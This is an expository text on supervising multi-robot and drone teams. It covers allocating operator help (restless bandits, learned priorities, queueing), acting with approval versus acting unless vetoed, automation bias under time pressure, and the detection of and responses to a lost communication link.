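A robot's condition can also change while it waits. A stuck robot may free itself, and one that is working well may be about to get stuck. Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021) treated the choice of which robot to help as a restless bandit problem in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*. A bandit problem involves dividing a limited resource among several options, as a gambler does when choosing between slot machines. It is restless if the options keep changing even when nobody chooses them.

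For each robot, the method requires the penalty for each time step and the chances of finishing the current task or getting stuck, with and without help. A robot's Whittle index is the hypothetical fee for help at which accepting help and going without are equally good, calculated for that robot alone. Operators help the robots with the highest positive indices.

Suppose Aircraft 12 loses the team 2 points for every minute until it finishes its last task. Without help, it has a 50% chance of finishing in each minute, so the expected loss is 4 points. A minute of help raises that chance to 80%. The extra 30 percentage points save 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points, which is the aircraft's index if using the operator's time loses the team no other points.

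Aircraft 23 has only a 10% chance per minute of finishing alone and a 20% chance with help. Its expected loss is 20 points, so its index is 0.1 × 20 = 2. The operator should help Aircraft 23, even though help makes less difference to its chance of finishing in the next minute.

Dahiya and colleagues tested the rule on simulated delivery robots in a city. With up to four robots and two operators, few enough to calculate the best possible policy, the rule's cost was at most 1.13 times the optimum. With larger fleets, the rule did better than sending operators to randomly chosen stuck robots. Once the program had calculated the indices, it assigned three operators among nine robots in about two millionths of a second, while a method that looked two steps ahead took 62 seconds.

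The index is meaningful only if raising the fee never makes help worthwhile where it was not before. Between 94% and 99.9% of randomly generated robots met this condition, depending on how heavily the calculation discounted the future. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (2026), a review of the field, describes similar methods for sending repairers to worn machines and allocating treatment after a mass-casualty event.

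The other assumptions are harder to satisfy in a drone team. The method assumes that robots are independent, but the ground party's schedule depends on Aircraft 41. It also assumes that operators are identical and lose no time switching between robots. In the maze experiment, an extra 1.6 seconds per interaction was enough to cancel the predicted benefit of a better schedule. The test of the index had no human participants.

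### Learning from the operator's choices

A designer may not know the probabilities that the index requires. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, instead learned priorities by watching an operator manage four robots, few enough to monitor at once. Their program gives each robot's state *s* a score φ(*s*) and assumes that the operator chooses robot *i* with probability:

P(*i*) = e^φ(*sᵢ*) / Σⱼ e^φ(*sⱼ*)

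A neural network adjusts the robots' scores until they fit the recorded choices. A robot that scores one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to get the operator's attention. With a larger fleet, the software switches the operator to the robot with the highest score.

The formula compares robots. If an operator helps Aircraft 41 while Aircraft 57 also needs help, the choice shows only that Aircraft 41 seemed more important. A simpler program trained to separate "helped" from "not helped" would treat the choice as evidence that Aircraft 57 did not need help. In a simulation with a known correct ranking, the comparative method picked the right robot out of twelve 79% of the time, compared with 32% for the simpler program.

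Twelve people then used the method to guide twelve simulated robots through rooms with hazards. They scored significantly better when the software chose the robot than when they chose it themselves (p < 0.001). They also found the job easier and felt significantly more successful, but the difference in how successful they felt was no longer significant after they saw their scores.

Forced switching did better in this study than in the Pittsburgh experiments, but the comparison was different. People in the manual condition watched twelve robots without a list of alerts, so the study does not show that learned switching would beat an open queue. An early version that only highlighted a recommended robot confused its users, whereas most people in the maze experiment liked guided mode best.

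The program can learn an operator's bad habits. If an operator tends to overlook weak radio links with four drones, the program will overlook them with forty. Priorities may also change as a fleet grows, a problem that Swamy and colleagues left for later work.

### Planning help in advance

In some missions, the software can schedule help before a robot requests it. In the Ukrainian cargo system, for instance, the operator expects to fly each drone by hand for the last few minutes. *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams* (Cai, Dahiya and colleagues, 2022) assumes that every robot has a fixed sequence of tasks and that the planner knows how long each task takes with and without help. It schedules help to minimize the time until the last robot finishes.

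The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. An exact solver took about five minutes for three robots with fifteen tasks each. Cai and colleagues wrote a faster program, Iterative Greedy, that alternates between two steps:

1. Find the robot due to finish last and schedule help for the task where it saves that robot the most time, provided that this does not delay the team.
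2. When no such task remains, look for a gap in which the operator is waiting for another robot, and help that robot earlier so that the gap shrinks.

Suppose Aircraft 12 will finish last, but the operator must first guide Aircraft 23 over a ridge that is still four minutes away. Helping Aircraft 23 reach the ridge sooner lets the operator finish guiding it and turn to Aircraft 12 earlier.

In over 90% of small test cases, missions scheduled with Iterative Greedy finished within 5% of the shortest possible time. Missions without help took about 21% longer than the optimum on average. The differences between scheduling methods shrank as the number of robots grew, because one operator had less time to help each robot. Iterative Greedy needs accurate task times, so it suits planned deliveries much better than a search that produces unexpected sightings.

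### Declining to join the queue

All these methods decide whom to help. A robot can also reduce the load by balking, or deciding not to ask. In a model that Naor published in 1969, a customer who finds *n* others in the system joins only if:

R ≥ n × C / μ

Here R is the value of the service, C is the loss from waiting per unit of time, and 1/μ is the average service time. Suppose an answer is worth 4 points to a drone, each second of waiting loses it 0.02 points, and each answer takes a minute. Every request ahead of the drone then reduces its gain by 1.2 points, so it should join the queue behind three other requests but not behind four.

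Naor's rule leaves out the harm that may result when a robot goes without help. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* tested a version that includes this harm, with five simulated boats monitoring water. A boat that did not ask for help had a 90% chance of failing if its battery was low, 40% if it was about to cross a dangerous area, and 20% if it was about to lose its connection. Each boat learned by trial and error when to join the queue for help, based on the type of problem, its remaining tasks and the queue's length.

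The learned policy cut the team's idle time by up to 68% compared with a first-in, first-out queue that every boat joined. It also beat shortest-job-first scheduling. Boats that knew the length of the queue waited 40% less than boats that didn't.

The conditions favoured balking. If every boat had joined the queue, requests would have kept the operator busy about 93% of the time, enough for long queues to form. A failure also did no lasting damage and only took the operator longer to fix. A drone that declines to report a low battery, however, may crash, so a designer would have to exclude some requests from the rule.

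### Weighing requests together

Those four methods date from 2018 to 2022. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, studied software agents that send questions to the same person and proved that no ranking calculated from each agent's own state is always optimal. In their model, an agent can search for missing information, ask the person, or continue with work that does not depend on the answer. It can also withdraw a question if it finds the answer first.

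A robot with other work to do may benefit from asking earlier, because the answer can arrive while it works. For example, Aircraft 41 could ask where to go next before it finishes the ravine. Under a rule that lets robots ask only when they are stuck, it would have to stop and wait for the answer.

The Pairwise Coordination Policy estimates how much the requests in each pair delay each other. Suppose two requests each take a minute to answer and lose 1 point per minute until answered. With separate operators, each would lose 1 point. With the same operator, they lose 3 in total because the second waits two minutes, so sharing the operator causes an extra loss of 1 point. The policy adds up these extra losses over all pairs instead of examining every combination of requests.

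Across 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average within 0.07% of the optimum. It was 18% to 31% lower than under three standard rules for deciding when to ask. The model assumes that a central controller knows how likely each search is to succeed and that the person is always right. It is not yet known whether adding up pairs works as well for a hundred drones, because more requests can interfere with one another at once.

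### Matching requests to people

With several operators, the software also has to pick a person. Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, score each operator as:

ability × [u(1 + τ) / (1 + u) − workload]

Ability measures how well the operator's estimated skills meet the needs of the problem, and *u* is the problem's urgency. Past speed, τ, is one minus the ratio of the operator's average answering time to a time limit. Workload is the operator's share of all the time the team has spent on failures. The system starts with no information about any operator's abilities and updates its estimates after each attempt.

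Suppose two equally able operators have a limit of 100 seconds. The first averages 30 seconds per answer and has done 55% of the work, while the second averages 70 seconds and has done 45%. For a problem with urgency 0.8, the first scores 0.21 and the second 0.13, so the problem goes to the first operator, who is faster. At urgency 0.2, the scores are −0.27 and −0.23, so it goes to the second, who has done less work.

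In simulations with one operator beside the robot and one at a distance, this rule resolved 95% of failures in time, compared with 78% under random assignment. Random assignment is a weak baseline, though, since the nearby operator met every deadline under both methods. Giving that person all the failures would presumably have resolved all of them in time, but with a very uneven workload. In a study with real users, who solved Sudoku puzzles while supervising a nursing robot, the method also reduced the robot's idle time.

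The formula accounts for the work each person has already done but not for whether that person is currently busy, which is an important gap for a drone team. Machinetta's estimates of current workload could fill it.

Other recent systems sort requests by the kind of help the robot needs. *MoRoCo* (2025) separates requests for confirmation, which any operator can answer, from requests for direct assistance at the robot's location. *HELP* (2026) divides fleet supervision between a floor operator, who watches the robots on site and resets them, and a teleoperator, who takes over by virtual-reality headset when the floor operator or a predictive model flags a robot. Each person needs training for only one job, and it is clear who should respond.

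### Separate fleets or a shared pool

When operators have the same job, a team can give each of them a fixed set of robots or let them all help any robot. According to queueing theory, the shared pool gives shorter waits. Suppose two operators each receive a request every 75 seconds and need a minute to answer it, on average. With separate queues and random arrivals, the average wait is four minutes. With one shared queue, it is about 1 minute 47 seconds, because neither operator sits idle while a request waits for the other.

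Experiments with people have found a smaller advantage. In *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009), pairs of operators directed 24 simulated search robots by setting waypoints. Pairs in which each operator controlled twelve robots searched a slightly larger area than pairs who shared all 24, but they did not find more victims.

Later comparisons added software that planned the robots' paths. This improved performance, but Lewis, Lee and colleagues (2011) warned in *Process and performance in human-robot teams* that it may have weakened operators' awareness of the situation. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2010), in *Teams for Teams*, called the results for team organization equivocal, while *Teams organization and performance in multi-human/multi-robot teams* reported that they favoured pairs who shared authority over the pool of robots. Some pairs with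 a shared pool instead divided the robots between them, and in others one person took charge while the partner assisted.

In *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey repeated the comparison with 48 people, again in pairs with 24 robots that planned their own paths. Each pair completed three 25-minute sessions. The two arrangements did not differ significantly in victims found, victims missed or marking errors.

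Operators who shared a pool of robots reported a lower workload than those with separate robots (p = 0.042), and the busier member of each pair was also less loaded (p = 0.012). Pairs sharing a pool talked for 178 seconds per session, compared with 53 for pairs with separate robots, and those who talked more made fewer errors. The statistical tests treated each person's three sessions as independent, so the workload difference is less certain than the p-values indicate.

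Gao and colleagues attribute the lower workload to backup behaviour, in which team members help with each other's work. If one half of the valley produces most of the sightings, an operator with a fixed set of aircraft may fall behind while the other waits. In a pool, the second operator can take some of the requests. Individual results also varied more within pool pairs, which would happen if the stronger partner did more of the work.

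In a simulation based on the experiment, backup helped when one operator slowed down. As that operator became up to six times slower, their working time rose to about three times their partner's with separate robots, but only about 1.5 times in a pool. The number of missed victims also grew more slowly in the pool. Backup added little when requests were spread evenly and predictably.

A pool also makes it easier for one operator to leave work to another. Gao and colleagues simulated an operator who sometimes ignored new requests for five seconds after becoming idle. The partner handled more requests as a result. When requests came evenly from both halves of the fleet, assigning each operator separate robots divided the work more fairly than a pool did.

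A request can go unanswered even when both operators are diligent, because each may see it and assume that the other has it. The pool display marked robots that a partner was already driving, but it did not ensure that anyone took a waiting robot. Two operators could also try to drive the same robot, and then had to settle the conflict by talking. Some pairs agreed in advance to divide the robots by number or location, but could still help each other.

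Software could offer each request to one operator at a time. It might give Aircraft 57's question to the first operator for 20 seconds, then pass it to the second, and take the default only if neither answers. A token would suit this because only one operator could hold it at a time. But a request might sit on a busy operator's screen until it expires while another operator is free, so the software would need a reasonable estimate of who is available.

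### Letting robots try first

Robots can also work on a problem among themselves before an operator is free. In *Towards Single-Operator Control of Tightly-Coordinated Robot Teams*, Kaminka and Elmaliach studied robots whose tasks depend on one another, so one breakdown can stop several robots and produce several requests. If the other robots sit idle until the operator has dealt with each request, they waste time they could spend helping.

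Kaminka and Elmaliach had three robot dogs move in a triangle, then disabled one so that it could not move or communicate. The other two had to find it. They first searched where it would be if it had fallen behind, then spread out in a spiral. Eight people tried several ways of sharing the search with the two robots, and the missing robot's location varied among three places.

In two of the three places, the team found the missing robot faster when the operator drove one robot and the other searched by itself than when the operator did all the driving. In the third, where the missing robot was far from its expected position, this arrangement was slightly slower, but the robots' early movements still helped the operator spot the missing robot sooner on camera.

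Only a person could start the joint search in this system, so each request still needed a person but took less work to handle. A drone team could let neighbouring aircraft respond before calling an operator, much as the OFFSET vehicles first tried to resolve their own traffic conflicts. But an aircraft that leaves its sector to look for a silent neighbour stops searching for hikers, so the team needs a limit on how many aircraft respond and how long they try.

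## Acting only with approval or acting unless stopped

Some requests will go unanswered however well software orders the queue, so the designer has to decide what an aircraft does when no operator replies. Suppose Aircraft 57 proposes to leave its sector and take a second look at a warm patch. Under management by consent, it goes only after an operator approves, so it stays in its sector if no one answers. Management by exception lets it go unless an operator objects in time.

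In the notation for handing over control, management by consent is written H, and the agent waits for the human however long that takes. Management by exception is written H(*T*)A, and the human has a time *T* to object before the agent carries out its proposal. Friday's five-minute time-out had the same form, but Friday asked an open question, whereas under management by exception the operator already knows what the machine will do if nobody replies. The earlier time-out calculation can help set *T*, as long as the response rate counts only people who have had time to understand the proposal.

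Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale of automation runs from level 1, where the computer offers no help, to level 10, where it ignores the person. Acting only with approval (consent) is level 5, and acting unless stopped (exception) is level 6.

### Four aircraft and one operator

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had operators supervise up to four simulated UAVs under manual control, consent and exception. According to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, consent gave the best performance scores and the highest ratings for trust and situation awareness. When the software was less reliable, operators' trust fell as the number of vehicles rose, but trust was higher when operators took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions.

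That advantage may not be robust. Cummings and Mitchell write in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that a second study by Ruff's group, in 2004, found no difference. But the 2007 review, which they also helped write, reports that both studies found an advantage for consent.

Cummings and Mitchell ran their own experiment with 12 people, who each directed four simulated UAVs against enemy air defences. Three people used each of four displays:

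- A text table listed the schedule.
- A timeline showed the same schedule as coloured bars.
- An advisory timeline also highlighted periods when the operator would be too busy and suggested moving a strike.
- An exception timeline armed and fired the weapons automatically. A box appeared up to 30 seconds before each action so that the operator could veto it.

Each participant completed a quiet session with 7 unexpected events and a busy one with 13. The displays made no significant difference in the quiet session. In the busy session, people with the advisory timeline scored lower than everyone else. People working by exception did about as well as those with the table or the plain timeline.

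Cummings and Mitchell treat the advisory timeline as a form of consent and contrast its low scores with Ruff's results. The comparison is loose because the advice covered only scheduling, and operators still armed and fired the weapons by hand. Much of the poor performance came from operators repeatedly asking headquarters for later strike times, which gave them more to track. This is a fault in one kind of advice and is weak evidence about approval in general.

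The experiment also tested what happens when an automatic action is wrong. Headquarters sometimes cancelled a target by text message, and an operator working by exception then had to connect the message to the veto box. Across all four displays, people destroyed seven wrong targets in the busy session and one in the quiet session. Each person nominally had three chances to make this mistake in the busy session and two in the quiet one, so the error rates were about 19% and 4%.

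People working by exception scored highest on questions about what was currently happening, but they destroyed more wrong targets than people with either of the other timelines. Cummings and Mitchell saw this as evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without looking for contradicting information. The evidence is weak because there were only eight errors in total, and the differences between displays were not significant. People with the text table also made more errors than those two timeline groups, and they fired every weapon themselves, so over-reliance on automatic firing cannot explain their mistakes.

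### Over-reliance under both rules

Management by exception has failed in combat. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* reports that the system used management by exception, giving operators about 15 seconds to veto an attack. The displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators lacked training on the very complex system.

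Requiring approval does not prevent over-reliance either. The same review describes experiments by Dunlap in which one person supervised four, six or eight simulated combat aircraft. The aircraft proposed plans, and the operator could accept them, reject them or submit an alternative. Because the proposals were usually correct, operators came to accept them automatically. As a result, they killed more non-targets when the level of automation was higher.

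However, people do not always trust software too much. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes an experiment in which people planned routes for one or three simulated aircraft. They took longer with the most automation because they spent time checking an aid they knew was imperfect.

Expertise and incentives also seem to affect automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four studies without the bias, experts worked on tasks that resembled their own jobs. Most of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result, or experts doing unfamiliar tasks.

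### When proposals outpace the operator

Suppose each of a hundred aircraft proposes a second look at something once every 25 minutes, so four proposals arrive per minute. One operator needs 30 seconds, on average, to understand a proposal and can therefore examine two per minute. If *a* is the arrival rate and *c* is the rate at which the operator can examine proposals, the share that nobody examines is:

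unexamined share = 1 − *c*/*a* = 1 − 2/4 = 50%

Under plain consent, the backlog grows by two proposals a minute. After half an hour, 60 are waiting, and a new one would wait 30 minutes. If each opportunity lasts two minutes and the software discards expired proposals, the operator examines about 120 proposals an hour and the team misses the other 120 opportunities.

Under management by exception with a two-minute window, the operator still examines about 120 proposals an hour, but the aircraft carry out the other 120 without anyone having looked at them.

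If 5% of proposals are wrong, the 120 unexamined ones contain 6 wrong actions and 114 right ones. Under consent, the team forgoes the 114 right actions to avoid the 6 wrong ones. Exception is better if a wrong action does less than 114/6 = 19 times as much harm as a right action does good. For an error rate *e*, this break-even ratio is (1 − *e*)/*e*, which is 99 at 1% and 4 at 20%. Exception suits second looks well because a mistaken one wastes a few minutes of flying. Crossing living hikers off the search list, however, could easily do hundreds of times as much harm as a correct deletion does good.

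An operator who can keep up on average will still miss some proposals, because several may arrive together. Suppose that they arrive at random, that reading times follow the exponential distribution from the earlier queueing model, that the operator takes proposals in order, and that opening one stops its clock. With *x* = *a*/*c*, a veto window of *w* minutes and *E* = e^(−(*c* − *a*)*w*), the unexamined share is:

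unexamined share = *x*(1 − *x*)*E* / (1 − *x*²*E*)

When *a* equals *c*, the formula becomes 1/(2 + *cw*). For an operator who can examine two proposals a minute, it gives these results:

| Proposals per minute | Unexamined with a 30-second window | Unexamined with a 2-minute window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 4% |
| 2 | 33% | 17% |
| 4 | 55% | 50% |
| 10 | 80% | 80% |

At one proposal a minute, the operator has plenty of spare time, and a longer window prevents most of the misses. At four or more a minute, a longer window changes little because the operator has no spare time. The designer then has to reduce the number of proposals or add operators.

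### The case for each rule

The main argument for management by consent is that an aircraft cannot carry out a mistaken proposal while its operator is busy, absent or out of contact. Under management by exception, the aircraft goes ahead in all three situations, so a failed radio has the same effect as an operator who has studied the proposal and found nothing wrong.

Critics of management by consent reply that approval can become routine clicking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval before each action as the strongest and slowest form of control, and warns that it degrades into rubber-stamping when people have many cases to process. In the worked example, an operator who approves each proposal after a five-second glance can clear twelve a minute. The backlog disappears, but the log lists every action as approved by a person. Under management by exception,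 the log can at least show which proposals nobody opened.

Designers can make operators less likely to approve proposals without checking them. The software could record how long each proposal was open, and a supervisor could insert some known to be wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends using known-wrong cases in training and, where employers measure throughput, protecting people from career penalties for overriding the machine. These steps help only if operators have enough time, since an operator who receives four proposals a minute cannot spend 30 seconds on each.

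Supporters of management by exception argue that it lets one person supervise more aircraft. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* links the highest capacities in its nine studies, eight to twelve vehicles, to the use of exception in navigation or mission decisions. But the study with twelve vehicles, which were cruise missiles, used exception for neither. The software navigated without any human involvement, and mission decisions required the operator's consent. High capacity may therefore depend more on relieving the operator of routine work than on letting the software carry out important decisions unless stopped.

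Working by exception also leaves operators less aware of what is happening. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Mitchell modelled the delays that follow a loss of awareness. Even in a highly automated system that worked by exception, these delays cut the predicted number of vehicles per operator by 36%, which would reduce a predicted capacity of 11 drones to 7. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues found that, in a simulated air traffic control task, people with less automation were faster to resolve conflicts that the software had missed.

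The most serious objection is that the veto window may be too short for an operator to notice a proposal, understand it and respond. If a case takes 30 seconds to understand and the timer keeps running, a 15-second window is too short even for an operator with nothing else to do. An operator in the middle of another 30-second case needs about a minute. A short window still lets operators catch obvious errors, such as a flight path through a crewed helicopter's airspace, but designers should count it as protection against only those errors and should not describe the remaining actions as reviewed.

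### Seven seconds to decide

In September 2026, critics told a hearing in Washington that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Several recent experiments have examined how people treat software's advice when they have only seconds to decide, but none compared systems that act only with approval with systems that act unless stopped.

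Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, showed 274 people ten videos from a delivery drone. In each one, the drone ran into trouble and the viewer had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. Software left six, four, two or one of the actions available. The correct action was available in every video except the last, where every choice led to a crash.

People given only one action were in effect approving or rejecting a single proposal. They decided faster and more accurately than people given more actions, but felt less morally responsible for the crash. Narrowing the choice from six actions to two did not significantly change accuracy or how responsible people felt. A designer who wants operators to feel responsible might offer two workable actions instead of one, but would lose the gain in accuracy.

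People offered a single option rejected it in 22 of 700 decisions. The software was right in nine out of ten videos, and rejecting the option could not save the drone, so this low rate isn't evidence that people clicked carelessly. The experiment cannot show how often people would catch a wrong proposal when a better choice exists.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, did test wrong advice. They gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries.

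When the AI was wrong on the easier images, cadets switched to its answer in about 8% of cases and the public in about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues also give rates of 3.9% and 9.0%, which appear to be lower because they also include trials with correct advice. Their other main finding, that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, is doubtful because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice and who had no reason to change it.

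Cadets may have resisted wrong advice because of their training, but they also knew more about AI and did better in practice rounds. Everyone in the experiment gave an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an operator reviewing a drone's proposal usually sees the proposal first. Asking operators for their own judgement first might reduce over-reliance, but a short veto window does not leave enough time for that.

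Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, gave 129 people 2, 5 or 10 seconds to view pairs of faces, and found that they relied more on the software when they had less time. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, cites earlier work that found the opposite, along with work that agrees.

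Time pressure can make AI advice more useful and its errors harder to catch. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI improved military intelligence analysts' assessments under time pressure. It also cites research by Hermanns and Teubner in which time pressure made people worse at telling correct AI output from faulty output, particularly in complex tasks. These findings are compatible because an aid that is usually right can raise average performance even if hurried users miss most of its mistakes.

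### Choosing a rule for each decision

A team can use different rules for different decisions. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues describe a system in which software plans routes and schedules refuelling without asking. The operator chooses where to focus the search, confirms that a target is hostile and approves any weapon release. Human guidance improved the system's performance by up to 50%, but did not significantly improve performance on tasks that needed fast, precise calculation.

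The rule can also vary within one task. *Cooperative interface of a swarm of UAVs* (2008) sets authority separately for observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. An aircraft might land automatically with no way for a human to intervene, or the operator might still be able to disconnect the autopilot. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020) suggests that designers also consider whether operators may change permissions in flight, for example by letting a drone track a possible victim without asking.

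Three properties of a decision can guide the choice: whether the team can undo it, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much time is available. The valley search offers a case of each kind:

| Decision | Can the team undo it? | Harm if wrong | Time available | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a two-minute detour | Yes | Small | Seconds | Act and report |
| Leave a ravine for another aircraft to search | Usually | Moderate | Several minutes | Exception, with a window of a few minutes |
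| Mark a ravine as fully searched | Only if someone doubts the record | Severe | Hours | Consent |
| Land at once in a clearing where people may be standing | No | Severe | Seconds | A rule that a person approved before take-off |

The last case is the hardest because the battery may run out over the clearing if the aircraft waits for consent, but no operator can examine the landing site within a few seconds. Someone has to settle the rule before the flight, for instance by choosing emergency landing sites away from paths. The agent can also ask earlier, while it still has enough battery to wait several minutes.

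Using both rules creates a new source of error, because operators can forget which one applies. In experiments reported by Ruff and Calhoun, people who assigned tasks to aircraft and then planned their routes worked faster when both steps had a similar level of automation than when only one was highly automated. A follow-up with a heavier workload found more signs that operators were acting on false beliefs about what the automation would do. An operator who mistakes an exception request for a consent request may leave it unanswered to stop the action, but the aircraft will go ahead. Each request should therefore state what will happen if the operator doesn't answer, such as "Leaves the ravine at 14:32 unless stopped".

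Switching every request from consent to exception whenever the queue grows would make this confusion more likely. It would also remove the need for approval just when operators have the least time to use a veto. A safer response to a long queue is to let aircraft make more small, reversible decisions alone and still require consent for the few that could do severe harm.

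## What aircraft do when no operator can be reached

An aircraft that needs an operator's consent for the most dangerous decisions may wait for an answer that never comes. One possible cause is lost link, the loss of the communication path between an aircraft and its operator. At first, the onboard program cannot distinguish lost link from a busy operator or a slow radio, because in each case it has sent a request and received no reply.

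### Busy, slow or gone

If Aircraft 41's operator is busy with other requests, the aircraft should keep to its usual time-out, which already allows for slow human replies. If the link is slow, an answer may be on its way, so the aircraft should delay any action it cannot reverse. If the link is lost, the aircraft should stop waiting for a reply.

An aircraft can distinguish these cases using signals that no person has to send. One is a heartbeat, a short message that a system sends at regular intervals to show that it is still connected. In MAVLink, a common drone messaging standard, radio links typically carry one heartbeat a second, and each end treats the other as disconnected after four or five missed heartbeats (*Heartbeat/Connection Protocol*). Another is an acknowledgement, a receipt for a particular message. The ground station can send one when a request arrives and another when an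 operator opens it.

| What Aircraft 41 receives | Likely situation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Regular heartbeats and a receipt, but no answer | The operator is busy | Keep the usual time-out |
| Irregular heartbeats and late receipts | The link is slow | Allow more time for the answer |
| Regular heartbeats but no receipts | The aircraft's own messages are not getting through | Resend, then treat the link as lost |
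| Nothing | The link or the ground station has failed | Start the lost-link behaviour |

The third case is easy to overlook because the aircraft can still receive signals from the ground. The Federal Aviation Administration's *UAS Lost Link* (2016), a notice to US air traffic controllers, counted a failure in either direction as a lost link.

Heartbeats can also give a false indication of whether a link is working. On an ArduPilot user forum, a drone builder named Corrado described a small computer on his aircraft that sent its own heartbeats to the autopilot, which therefore never detected that the link to the ground had failed. The opposite error occurs when a healthy program sends its heartbeats unevenly. MAVSDK's *Heartbeat Watchdog*, a guide for programmers, warns that such delays can make the other end declare the connection lost.

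Rare errors add up in a large team. If a radio loses one heartbeat in ten at random, the chance of losing five in a row is one in 100,000. A hundred aircraft, each expecting one heartbeat a second, should receive 360,000 an hour, so a limit of five missed heartbeats would cause about three false alarms an hour across the team. If the radio loses three in ten, the number rises to about 600. Waiting for ten missed heartbeats would cut the 600 to one or two, and would delay the response to a real failure by only five seconds. Real losses come in clusters, for instance when an aircraft passes behind a ridge, so a designer should set the limit from recorded gaps instead of this calculation, which assumes random losses.

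If Aircraft 41 wrongly concludes that it has lost contact, it may fly home when it could have finished its work in the ravine. If it fails to detect a real loss of contact, it may circle until its battery is too low for the flight back. The first response to silence should therefore be easy to reverse, with more drastic steps only if the silence lasts.

### Declaring the link lost

International standards treat the loss of a link in stages. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Aeronautical Telecommunications, Vol VI* (2025) reproduces the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation. Under these rules, a link that becomes unusable is at first classed as "interrupted", and the system enters the lost-link state only if the interruption outlasts a set decision time. The standards don't specify this time in seconds, because it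 has to suit the airspace. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*, which covers the underwater version of that software, gives a default of five seconds. The failsafe triggers whether the vehicle has travelled out of range or someone has switched off the ground station.

Under the ICAO standards, an aircraft whose signal returns stays in the lost-link state until a remote pilot acts. This prevents the aircraft from switching in and out of that state on a weak signal, but the rule could occupy the operators of a large team for some time after an outage.

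These standards became applicable on 26 November 2026, the date ICAO chose when it adopted them in 2021. The rules on what the aircraft should do next are further behind. An ICAO progress report in the ITU's *Report of the Director on the Activities of the Radiocommunication Sector* (2023) includes a draft requirement for a "pre-programmed and predictable flight profile". Operators would load the lost-link procedure before take-off and could update it in flight while the link still worked. ICAO's technical commission has recommended postponing these operating rules to November 2030, according to *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (Diotalevi, 2026). The postponement was on the ICAO Council's agenda for spring 2026 (Council of the European Union, *EU coordination for the 237th session of the ICAO Council*, 2026).

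National rules already rely on aircraft behaving predictably when they lose their link. In US airspace, an aircraft that loses its link may transmit the code 7400. Under FAA's *Section 2. Beacon/ADS-B Systems*, the controller then looks up the lost-link procedure in the aircraft's approval documents and coordinates with others so that the aircraft can follow it. Britain was due to adopt the code in May 2026, according to Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400*.

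Much of the lost-link guidance was written for larger aircraft. RTCA's *Guidance Material* (2023) on standard lost-link procedures excludes rotorcraft and small drones flown under the FAA's existing Part 107 rules. A proposed US rule, Part 108, would cover routine flights beyond the pilot's sight at or below 400 feet. Operators would have to ensure good communications coverage, particularly for lost-link cases, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

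### Choosing a lost-link behaviour

A designer has seven main options, and each suits a different cause of the silence.

| Behaviour | When it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | The interruption is probably short | The battery drains, and the aircraft may be holding where no signal can reach it |
| Climb to regain contact | Terrain is blocking the signal | The aircraft may enter other traffic, and height does not help if the ground station has failed |
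| Return | The aircraft knows its position and has enough battery | The task stops, and many aircraft may arrive together |
| Land | The battery is low and a person chose the site beforehand | People or obstacles may have moved onto the site |
| Continue the approved task | The results will still be useful later | Nobody can correct a mistake or pass on new information |
| Relay the request through a teammate | A neighbour is in range and has a link | The neighbour may have to leave its own task, and each extra radio hop can fail |
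| End the flight deliberately | The aircraft is about to leave its permitted area and nothing else has worked | The aircraft is lost and may injure people below |

These responses can form a sequence. Aircraft 41 might hold for 20 seconds, climb to the rim of the ravine, and try to pass its request through Aircraft 42. If that fails, it can go back to filming, because its images will be just as useful when it lands. It flies home once its battery falls to the reserve needed for the return trip.

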